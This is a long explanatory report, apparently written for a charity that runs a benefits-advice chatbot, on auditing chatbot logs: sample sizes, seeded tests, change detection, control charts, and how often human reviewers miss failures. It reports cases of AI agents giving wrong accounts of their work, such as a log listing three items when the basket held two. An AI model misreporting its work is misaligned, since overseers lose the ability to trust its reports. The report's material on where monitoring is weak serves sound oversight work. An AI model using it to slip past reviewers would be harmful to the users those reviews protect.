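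The monthly and quarterly schedules in the table take the same number of hours. Reading small, frequent batches finds common failures sooner, because a sample of 50 is enough to reveal them and most of the delay is the wait for the next audit. The schedule makes no difference for a 0.1% failure, because the delay depends on the total number of conversations read. A charity that read 50 conversations a quarter instead of 50 a month would triple every delay, to six months for a 1% failure and five years for a 0.1% failure.

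### Forty failures before the first discovery

Each conversation has a 50 in 2,000 chance, or one in forty, of being in the sample, so on average about forty failures occur before the reviewer reads one. This number is the same for any rare failure, because one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find but happens a tenth as often. If N is the monthly traffic, n the sample size and p the failure rate, a rare failure occurs Np times a month and takes about 1/(np) months to find, so about N/n failures occur in that time. The number is higher for common failures because many occur before the next audit.

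Whether forty failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a local office, forty people make a wasted trip or phone call, and the charity can correct the page. But suppose the hand-over rule has stopped working and four users a month mention self-harm. The monthly audit would take ten months on average to reveal the fault, and by then forty people would have asked for help and received benefits advice. If such conversations were rarer, the same number of failures would occur before the audit found the fault, but over a longer period.

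The harm falls only in proportion to the number of conversations read. To cut the average number of people harmed from forty to about four, the reviewer would have to read 500 conversations a month, which takes 42 hours. For a severe failure, the charity needs a check that can detect it before a user is harmed.

### Testing equipment that is seldom needed

A chemical plant has the same problem with an emergency valve. The valve stays open for years, and if it seizes, nobody will know until it fails to close in an emergency. Engineers therefore run proof tests, operating the equipment at fixed intervals to reveal hidden faults. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a formula for how much protection this gives.

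Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and engineers test every T years and immediately repair any fault they find. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance of a fault during one interval. A fault lasts half the interval on average. The equipment is therefore out of action for about λT/2 of the time on average, which is also the chance that it will fail in an emergency.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, applies the formula to an imaginary valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year. The plant shuts down for a full test every four years, so the average unavailability is 0.016 × 4/2, or 3.2%. Engineers can also move the valve part of the way without stopping the plant. This partial test reveals a failed solenoid or a stuck valve, which together account for 0.009 faults a year, but it cannot show whether the valve closes fully. If engineers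 run this test every three months, the faults it can reveal contribute only 0.1% to the unavailability. The full test every four years is still the only way to find the remaining 0.007 faults a year, which contribute 1.4%, for a total of 1.5%. Even an hourly partial test would leave the total at 1.4%, because it would still miss those faults.

A seeded test is a proof test of a chatbot's safety system. Suppose the hand-over rule breaks about once every two years, perhaps because someone edits the software around it. If a member of staff sends the chatbot a message about suicide once a month and checks the response, each breakdown lasts half a month on average, so the rule is broken about 2% of the time. Each breakdown affects about two users, compared with the forty it would affect if the charity relied on reading logs.

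Even two affected users may be too many. HSE explains that proof tests are supposed to find a fault before a real emergency occurs, so the number of emergencies expected between tests must be far below one. If users mention self-harm four times a month, a monthly test is much too infrequent. With a daily test, about 0.13 mentions are expected between tests, and about one breakdown in fifteen would affect a user. Software can send the test message and check the reply for the crisis line's number, so daily testing need not take much staff time.

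The charity can also err by testing only part of the function. An automated test that stops when the crisis number appears does not show whether the transfer reaches an adviser. If the link to the advisers' queue breaks once every five years and staff try it once a year, the full hand-over will be unavailable about 10% of the time, however often the automated test runs. At least some tests therefore have to continue until a person answers.

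### What seeded tests can and cannot show

One seeded test is enough to expose a total outage, but a safety system that works some of the time may pass a single test. Suppose the content filter misses half of the abusive messages it should block. One test reveals the problem half of the time, and five reveal it 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, of the time. If the filter misses one message in ten, five tests have only a 41% chance of revealing the problem. The charity would need 29 test messages for a 95% chance, which is a manageable number.

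The calculation assumes that the tests succeed or fail independently. A filter will usually give the same result on the same text, so five copies of one message may detect little more than a single test would. The five messages should differ in wording, length and position in the conversation.

Even when the test messages vary, the staff who write them know what the safety system is looking for. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that the standard formulas assume test conditions identical to those of a real demand, which is often unrealistic. A tester may write "I want to kill myself", while a user whose claim has failed may write "it won't matter after Friday". The hand-over rule could pass every test and still miss most of the people it is for. The bound from a clean set of tests applies only to messages like those in the set, so the charity needs to take wording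 from real conversations, with any identifying details removed.

Rausand and Lundteigen also list the assumptions that a test introduces no new faults and that repairs are perfect. Either can be false for a chatbot. Test conversations that look like ordinary traffic could enter the monthly sample and distort the failure count, so the software should label them in the log but hide the label from the chatbot. After a repair, staff should rerun the whole set of test conversations, because a new instruction that makes the chatbot more alert to suicide might also make it hand over everyone who writes that the benefits system is killing them.

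Some parts of a safety system are hard to test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would use it up, and that some tests would expose workers to other hazards. At the charity, the adviser on duty is similarly hard to test. An unannounced fake crisis would show how the adviser responds, but it could distress them and delay a real caller. Warning the adviser would avoid the distress but make the test less realistic.

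### Faults that end before the audit

The delay formula assumes a fault continues until someone finds it. Suppose instead that the search step fails for six hours one Sunday, and the chatbot answers from memory until the service restarts. About 17 conversations are affected, or 0.8% of the month's total, and a random sample of 50 has a 34% chance of including at least one. If the reviewer misses them all, the next audit won't catch them, because it samples a different month.

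Seeded tests do worse on short faults unless they are frequent, because a test shows only how the service behaves at that moment, whereas the log preserves evidence of a fault after it has ended. A test every T hours catches an outage of d hours with probability d/T, as long as d is shorter than T. A monthly test has a less than 1% chance of catching the six-hour failure, and a daily test has a 25% chance. A test every six hours would catch it.

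*Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a type of chart that engineers use to monitor industrial processes. It shows that guaranteed detection requires a stricter condition for a fault that comes and goes than for a permanent one. It suggests shortening the sampling interval, at the risk of more false alarms. Hourly seeded tests would carry the same risk. With 720 tests a month, even one harmless network error per thousand tests would send staff looking for a nonexistent fault about every six weeks.

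### Auditing after a change

Many faults begin when someone changes the service, so the charity can audit after each change as well as at the start of the month. Suppose new instructions make the chatbot leave out the savings limit in 10% of conversations. Under the monthly schedule, about 100 people would receive the faulty answer before the audit. The first 50 conversations after the change arrive within about 18 hours and would contain about five failures. A reviewer who read those conversations the next day would almost certainly see the problem.

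Those 50 conversations have the same 5% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time as any other 50. Seeded tests are more useful because staff can run them before the first user arrives. After a change, it would therefore be sensible to run the full set of seeded tests immediately and then read a batch of early conversations.

The charity knows when it edits its own instructions or filter settings, but it may not know when the supplier changes the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several changes a supplier can make, including further training, a different hidden instruction, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes in 189 models offered by ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, its software requested a single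 token (a word or part of a word) from each service and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that the model had changed.

The study found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services but could not confirm them independently. Two providers replied that they could not share details, though one said it made changes regularly. If 15% of services change in about four months and the changes happen at random, nearly 40% would change within a year. All but three of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so a charity that rents a closed model might see fewer changes. A shift in probabilities also doesn't necessarily mean that the answers have become worse.

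The method costs an estimated 14 cents a year but works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary text replies. It sends the same prompts repeatedly and accumulates statistical evidence that the replies have changed. The prompts stay the same across models and after each change, so a small organisation would not have to design new ones. More simply, the charity could send twenty fixed benefits questions every week, have an adviser compare the replies with earlier ones, and run an audit if they clearly differ.

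Audits after changes cannot replace the monthly ones, because a service can get worse even if nobody changes it. For example, benefit rates rise in April, so an answer that was correct in March becomes wrong unless someone updates the guidance.

### When a year of clean audits counts as one sample

Twelve clean monthly audits add up to 600 conversations. If the service stayed the same all year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, compared with 5.8% for one month. But if the supplier replaced the model at the end of September, only the 150 conversations from October to December come from the present service, and the bound is 2%.

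An unnoticed change makes the pooled figure misleading. Suppose a failure began in December and affects 2% of that month's conversations. The average rate for the year is only 0.17%, so the 0.5% bound holds for the year. But December's rate is four times that bound, and more than a third of samples of 50 conversations from that month would contain no failures.

Vets have a way to use old evidence while giving it less weight than new evidence. A country that has found no infected cattle for years may want to show that it is free from a disease, but the disease could have arrived since the last tests. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, by Martin and colleagues (2007), introduced a method that estimates how likely each part of a surveillance system is to find the disease if it is present. This remains the reference method, according to *Review state-of-the-art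 of output-based methodological approaches*, by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024). Analysts can update the result after every period to allow for the chance that the disease has since been introduced. Under the World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, analysts should likewise account for the declining value of older information.

The analyst updates P, the probability before an audit that the service is free from a particular failure, in two steps. A clean audit raises P to P / (1 − (1 − P)q). The analyst then multiplies the result by 1 − i, where i is the chance that the failure arises before the next audit. For example, if a failure would affect 1% of conversations, q is 39% and i is 5% a month, a charity that starts at 50% confidence rises to 62% after a clean audit. Its confidence falls to 59% over the following month and rises to 71% after the next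 clean audit.

Confidence eventually stops rising because each clean audit adds only as much as is lost over the following month. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) calculated this ceiling for polio in Australia in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*. Each month of surveillance had an 8.4% chance of detecting the virus if one person in 100,000 was infected, and they estimated the chance of a new introduction at 0.28% a month. Even with no positive results, confidence that Australia was free from polio at that level could never exceed 96.9%.

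In the notation above, the ceiling just after a clean audit is (1 − i/q) / (1 − i), which is 92% for the charity's 1% failure. For a 0.1% failure, q is slightly below the 5% monthly chance of a new fault, and the formula gives no useful ceiling. The charity would lose more confidence each month than a clean audit could restore, so it would become less sure over time even if every audit were clean.

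These results depend heavily on i, which is largely a guess. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* analysed 22 years of surveillance in an island population where nobody had found the infection. Assuming the infection would affect at least 1% of the koalas if it were present, the probability that the population was free of it was 96.5% with a 1% yearly chance of introduction, but only 38.9% with a 20% chance. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, initially used yearly chances of 1% and 5%, equivalent to one introduction every 100 or 20 years. The disease reappeared in Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak. Meletis and colleagues say that such probabilities are almost impossible to estimate from data because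 there are too few comparable introductions.

Unlike the vets, the charity makes many of the relevant changes itself and can record their dates. It can discard old evidence when a known change could affect the failure in question, and use the discount only for changes it might have missed. For instance, it need not discard last month's evidence about savings limits when a crisis-line number changes.

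### Telling whether the service has got worse

The reviewer would need to read about 1,140 conversations in each month, which would take roughly 95 hours a month, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. The sample size is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02².

With 50 conversations in each month, the difference would be significant on a standard exact test only if the counts were at least as uneven as zero and six. A true doubling from 2% to 4% would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. By the formula above, a monthly sample of 50 is about large enough to detect a jump from 2% to 20%.

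A control chart uses more of the history. The reviewer plots each month's share of failures against the long-term average and investigates any point more than three standard deviations away. If a service's known failure rate is 2% and the reviewer samples 50 outputs a month, four failures in a sample would cross the upper limit. This would happen by chance about once in five years if the rate stayed at 2%. If the rate rose to 4%, a sample would cross the limit after about seven months on average.

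This works only if the charity knows its normal failure rate, which is hard to establish from small samples. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, recommends between 119 and 200 cases per point when the failure rate is 2.5%. He notes that processes that fail less often need more data to monitor. He also recommends at least 25 to 35 points before concluding that a process is stable. Collecting that many would take two to three years with monthly audits and six to nine with quarterly ones.

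An alternative for rare failures is the g-chart, on which each point is the number of conversations the reviewer read between one failure and the next. A higher point means a better service. Benneyan recommends the g-chart particularly for failure rates below 1%. Jones and Fleming (2022), in *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, illustrate it with an invented anaesthetist who has 100 cases a month and fails a quality measure in 2.5% of them. On a monthly chart, it would take at least seven months of nearly perfect results to judge an improvement. The g-chart of the same data showed trends that the monthly chart hid, because the count of cases since the last failure carries over from one month to the next.

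For the charity, a 2% failure rate means an average of 49 clean conversations between failures. The usual upper limit is then about 198, so four months of clean audits would suggest that the service had improved. The chart is much weaker at showing that the service had got worse, because its lower limit would be below zero and even two consecutive failures could not cross it. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) tested four types of chart set to give similarly few false alarms, and found that the g-chart could show falls in the failure rate but not rises.

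The fastest chart in that comparison was the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running score. With a normal failure rate of 1% and a chart designed to detect a doubling, each failure adds 0.68 to the score and each success subtracts 0.01, but the score never falls below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches about 3.5, which requires at least six failures fairly close together. When the rate doubled to 2%, the CUSUM took 750 cases on average to raise the alarm, compared with 1,000 for the monthly type of chart. At 50 conversations a month, those are delays of 15 and 20 months. When the rate tripled to 3%, the CUSUM took 320 cases, or a little over six months.

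For a charity that mainly fears deterioration, the CUSUM is therefore the better choice, and a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic. A reviewer who prefers to count the conversations between failures can treat a run of short gaps as a rough warning. At a 2% failure rate, the next failure comes within ten conversations about 18% of the time, so three such gaps in a row would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. For both methods, the reviewer must put the sampled conversations in date order before scoring them, because a random order would scatter a cluster of failures across the month.

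## How many failures reviewers notice in experiments

Experimenters can measure reviewer sensitivity by giving people material with known errors and counting how many they find. Psychologists have done this with images for two decades, and newer experiments use AI-drafted medical messages, computer code and the records of AI agents. None of these experiments reproduces a monthly review of chatbot logs, but the closest ones suggest that a competent person can easily miss half of the errors.

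### Rare targets in visual search

Weapons are very rare in the luggage that airport screeners search, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that rarity itself makes people miss more targets. When they cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of mammograms, skin lesions and driving scenes. It affects both novices and professionals, including radiologists and airport security officers.

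Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from harmless items about as well as before, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. The shift was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. Inattention may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

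A fairly common category can contain very rare members. About one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer, a researcher explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. His team used about 200 million trials from a phone game in which players screen luggage. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) describes detection of the rarest items as "catastrophically low". In the charity's log, one conversation in ten might contain some fault, but only one in a thousand might contain a failed hand-over. A reviewer who has learned to look for missing savings limits may stop looking for failed hand-overs.

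It is unclear how far these results apply to reading text. All the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined use images, and there seems to be no equivalent experiment on content moderation or log review. Someone searching an image decides within seconds and may press "absent" out of habit, whereas the charity's reviewer spends five minutes on each conversation. Many laboratory participants also learn after every trial whether they were right, while log reviewers rarely learn what they missed. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect.

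Without such feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories broadened a category as its members became rarer. Likewise, as a chatbot improves, a reviewer might count smaller and smaller faults as failures, so that the monthly count stays level. The charity therefore can't use the 30% miss rate from visual search to estimate how many failures its own reviewer will miss.

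### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a closer comparison, an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

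At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, so on average they caught at most 35% of the errors. Five of the 20 flagged the child's diabetic emergency, and only one caught and corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, so they were not rare enough for rarity to explain why the doctors missed them. The researchers suggest that the many good drafts lulled the doctors into relying on the AI. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted its performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. The doctors were trying to answer patients, though, so an adviser whose only job is to look for faults may do better.

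There is less evidence about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note for a doctor to sign. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of these tools measure time and workload, not whether doctors catch errors. *One note in three* (2026) used AI models to look for errors in notes from three scribes already in use. A physician upheld 20 of 21 errors the models had verified, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 they checked. Clinicians evidently recognise most of these errors when shown them, but finding them in an unmarked note is harder.

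### People checking agents and code

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested people on something closer to a chatbot log. An AI agent had browsed the web to answer a question. Participants saw a record of its steps and screenshots and judged whether its answer was correct. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They could use the web freely and took just under four minutes per answer on average, nearly as long as the charity's reviewer spends on a conversation.

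Each participant reviewed four answers with the standard display and four with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The published figures imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Even if the 24 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about a third to three-quarters. The new display helped participants find errors faster, but when they missed one, it left them more confident that the wrong answer was right.

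Participants often checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In an earlier experiment with 12 people, several accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The group recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between the displays. The charity's reviewer could similarly approve a conversation in which the chatbot asks sensible questions and adds up the payments correctly but applies the rules for the wrong benefit.

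Knowing that a machine produced the work may not help reviewers much. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 61% said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. But they also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, while more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. The charity's reviewer might therefore miss more failures in long conversations about several benefits than in short ones about opening hours.

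### What a sensitivity of 50% does to the audit

A reviewer who recognises half of the failures they read has a 39% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 2% of conversations when they read 50, compared with 64% for a reviewer who recognises every failure. The formulas in the earlier sections give the effects on the upper confidence bound and the delay. The table includes sensitivities of 35%, the most that the doctors achieved on average, and 25%, their result for the child's diabetic emergency.

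| Reviewer sensitivity | Detection probability for a 2% failure | Upper bound after a clean audit | Mean delay with monthly audits | Failures before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 5.8% | 1.1 months | 43 |
| 50% | 39% | 11.6% | 2.0 months | 81 |
| 35% | 30% | 16.6% | 2.9 months | 115 |
| 25% | 22% | 23.3% | 4.0 months | 160 |

If a reviewer notices only 35% of failures, an audit could be clean even if one conversation in six contained a failure. The charity can't assume this rate applies to its own reviewer, who is not a doctor working through an inbox, but it has no better reason to assume that its reviewer notices every failure.

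### Errors on the page and errors outside it

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, even when the evidence was on the page and they didn't need outside facts. A patient's symptoms, for example, are in the message, and a doctor knows what they can mean, but noticing outdated vaccination advice requires knowing the latest guidance.

More reading time does not make up for missing knowledge either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors looked for bugs that researchers had inserted into computer code. They took a median of 50 minutes, but some did not know the software libraries involved. If the charity's reviewer also lacks relevant knowledge, having the official guidance open beside the log would help more than reading each conversation twice.

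Sometimes the record itself is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The charity's software can also record a hand-over when no adviser is on duty.

Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of the failures that are visible in the transcript but only 20% of those that require outside facts to spot. If each kind affects 2% of conversations, one audit has a 55% chance of catching a visible failure and an 18% chance of catching one that requires outside facts. Using the average sensitivity of 50% would give 39% for both, so the charity would overestimate its chance of catching the failures its reviewer is least able to recognise.

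### Whether two reviewers count the same failures

Measuring a miss rate requires agreement on which replies failed, but reviewers can read the same reply and disagree. OpenAI reports that mental health clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT response to a sensitive conversation was desirable. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers, and two clinical reviewers judged whether each error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers agreed on 81 of 117 cases (69%).

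Percentages like these can overstate how well reviewers agree. Suppose two advisers each read the charity's 50 conversations and flag two failures, with none in common. They agree on 46 of the 50, or 92%, only because most conversations are plainly fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what would be expected by chance. It is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. The two advisers would agree 92.3% of the time by chance, so their kappa is slightly below zero.

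The same problem arises when failures are common. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI grader and human annotators agreed on 78–87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39 because most of the dialogues were harmful and much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

Agreement depends heavily on the question. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of 0.74–0.82 for whether a model had explicitly refused a request, 0.16–0.50 for a score on a five-point scale, and 0.08–0.25 for a more complex judgement about intent. "Did the reply show the crisis line's number?" is therefore a much better audit question than "How safe was the reply, from one to five?", though it covers less of what could go wrong.

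### What written criteria and a second reader change

A written rule helps most when the case is clear. In *BabelSafe* (2026), annotators were given the relevant safety rule and decided whether a text broke it. Their answers matched the dataset's labels 88% of the time for simple user requests, but only 73% for model responses written to fall near the boundary. A language model produced the labels, so some mismatches may be its mistakes.

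Rules can also settle a recurring dispute in advance. The annotators in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) had instructions to label a reply safe if it discussed a risk without recommending or normalising the dangerous action. On the 45 replies that both annotators labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66, and they resolved every disagreement by discussion.

None of these studies compares the same people with and without written criteria. *One note in three* makes this comparison with AI models as reviewers. Changing only the review instruction, for the same model and evidence, raised the share of suspected errors that the model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. People may be less sensitive to wording, but this is another reason for the charity to keep the same definition of failure from month to month.

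Better wording cannot remove every disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between disagreements caused by misapplied rules, ambiguous rules and differences in values. If two advisers disagree about whether the chatbot should tell a user how to appeal against a decision that was probably correct, the charity's managers have to choose a policy.

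A second reader can catch some of the failures the first one missed. If two advisers each recognise half of the failures and miss them independently, together they recognise 1 − 0.5², or 75%. When both read the same 50 conversations, the chance of detecting a failure that occurs in 2% of conversations rises from 39% to 53%. If the second adviser reads a different 50 instead, which takes the same time, the chance is 63%. Reading the same conversations is more useful for finding out where the two disagree, so a sensible compromise might be for both to read ten in common and divide the rest.

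Assuming independence is also optimistic, since two advisers with the same training may share a misconception. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets in visual search. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people find more of the rare ones, but false alarms also rose.

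The charity could adapt that remedy by hiding a few transcripts with known failures in the reviewer's monthly batch and revealing them afterwards. Unlike a seeded test, this tests the reviewer without touching the live service. The planted failures have to resemble the ones that matter. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets into a search for letters and found that the benefit for each letter depended on how often they had planted it. Planting rude replies would probably do little to help a reviewer notice missed hand-overs.

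Planted transcripts also give the charity its own estimate of reviewer sensitivity. If the reviewer finds five out of ten, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%. Planting five each month gives 60 in a year, and finding 30 of them would narrow the interval to between 37% and 63%. The planted transcripts must stay out of the failure count.

### When an AI assistant helps the reviewer

A language model can read the same 50 conversations and point out possible failures. Models already did better than people at some tasks like this in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did.

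Models and people tend to notice different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviewers' comments on 240 proposed code changes with comments from ChatGPT-4, now an old model. ChatGPT found only 10% of the problems that the people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted replies, while two versions of an automated grader flagged 43 and 36. The physicians found more errors in clinical reasoning, while the graders more often flagged unclear communication.

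An assistant's suggestions can improve the final review less than these differences imply. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs with planted problems, and gave some of the developers a review written by ChatGPT to start from. Those developers found more of the low-severity problems, but the groups did not differ significantly on the more serious ones. The charity could see something similar if its assistant's comments on tone took up the reviewer's afternoon.

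The assistant can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent's report was wrong. When participants accepted wrong answers, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with this display, compared with 3.6 with the standard one. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

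Some assistants are unreliable at detecting one kind of failure but useful for detecting others. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that AI scanners broadly agreed with human grades of agent transcripts. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for failures of the agent's tools, its flags were almost unrelated to the human grades. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* reports that automated judges systematically confused discussing a danger with endorsing it. A benefits assistant with that weakness might flag every reply that mentions fraud penalties.

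The charity can test an assistant on its planted transcripts, one kind of failure at a time, before the reviewer relies on it. In the monthly audit, the reviewer should record a judgement on each conversation before seeing the assistant's. The assistant then cannot persuade them to dismiss a failure they have already noticed, and the charity can count how many failures each found that the other missed.

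## What small chart reviews in medicine have found

Hospitals have run a close equivalent of the lightweight audit for more than twenty years. Every two weeks, a few staff read a small random sample of patient records and count the cases in which medical care harmed the patient. The usual method is the Global Trigger Tool, which the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) developed in 2003. The systematic review *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* covers studies of this and similar tools in which reviewers read more than 550,000 records at 932 hospitals.

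### How the Global Trigger Tool works

Griffin and Resar (2009) set out the procedure in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*. Staff randomly select ten records of adults discharged in a given two-week period. They wait at least 30 days after discharge, so that the record shows whether the patient had to come back. Two reviewers, usually experienced nurses, then each review all ten records separately.

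The reviewers check the discharge codes, drug charts, laboratory results and notes for a list of clues, called triggers, rather than reading each record from beginning to end. One trigger is a dose of vitamin K, which reverses the blood thinner warfarin. Another is a blood test showing that the patient's blood clots far too slowly. Reviewers use the triggers only to decide where to read closely. The slow-clotting result counts as harm only if the notes show that the patient bled or suffered some other injury. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* puts the share of triggers that point to real harm at about 30%.

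Each reviewer spends at most 20 minutes on a record, however long it is. IHI introduced the limit because reviewers in early tests tended to choose the thinner records, so the sample was no longer random. With the limit, reviewers will miss some harm in the thickest records.

The two nurses compare their findings and agree on a list of events. A physician then decides which events count and how severe they were. The physician works from the summary and consults the records only when something is unclear, so this check can remove a false alarm but will rarely uncover an event that both nurses missed. The second nurse prevents more misses, since Griffin and Resar estimate that a reviewer working alone catches about 75% of events.

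The tool counts physical injuries from medical care that led to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or to death. It includes injuries that nobody could have prevented, because views on preventability change and would distort comparisons over time. It leaves out harm from not receiving needed treatment.

Each reviewer needs at least three hours a fortnight, and the physician half an hour, so a hospital spends about 13 hours a month on 20 records. That is roughly three times what the charity spends on 50 conversations.

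### Harm that nobody had reported

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the tool with two cheaper methods: voluntary reporting by staff, and the Patient Safety Indicators, software that searches discharge codes for signs of complications. They used 795 randomly selected records from three large American hospitals, all known for their safety programmes. Together the three methods found 393 harmful events.

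| Method | Events found | Of these, contributed to a death | Harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 4 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 4 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages come from one hospital, where a separate physician-led team reviewed the same patients' full records. The trigger tool's advantage was smallest for deaths. The software found as many as the reviewers did, but eight deaths are too few to compare the methods reliably.

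A sensitivity of 94.9% is far above what reviewers achieved in the experiments on AI-drafted messages and agents' answers. Part of the difference comes from how Classen and colleagues measured sensitivity. They counted a harmed patient as identified if the reviewers found any one of that patient's injuries. The team doing the fuller check also relied on written records, so neither team could find harm that nobody had written down. The research team had four first-stage reviewers and two physicians, more than a hospital would normally use. IHI paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it.

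Voluntary reports have missed most harmful events at other hospitals too. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) covers four years of the tool's use at a 650-bed Swedish hospital. Reviewers read 20 records a month, 960 in all, and found 271 harmful events affecting 197 patients. Staff had reported only 17 of the 271, or 6.3%. At a Texas health system, Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) found that voluntary reports and the Patient Safety Indicators together would have revealed less than 5% of the events that arose in hospital.

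The Swedish staff were willing to file reports and submitted 24,834 in those four years, including reports of near misses and risks. If the sample was typical, about 36,000 harmful events occurred in the same period, and only about 2,300 of them were reported. Infections caught in hospital were the most common type, accounting for 120 of the 271 events. Staff may see such infections as an ordinary part of hospital work.

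Reports are still worth collecting, because different methods find different problems. New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, in *The global trigger tool* (2016), cites a British hospital that tried seven ways of finding harm and saw relatively little overlap in what they found.

Even a small sample can lead to a specific fix. Griffin and Resar describe OSF Healthcare, a group of six hospitals in Illinois that reads 20 records a month. Reviewers at one of its hospitals noticed that patients sent home on warfarin kept being readmitted, and the hospital set up a clinic to manage their treatment. The reviewers could spot this problem without an accurate readmission rate.

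### Ten records or seventy

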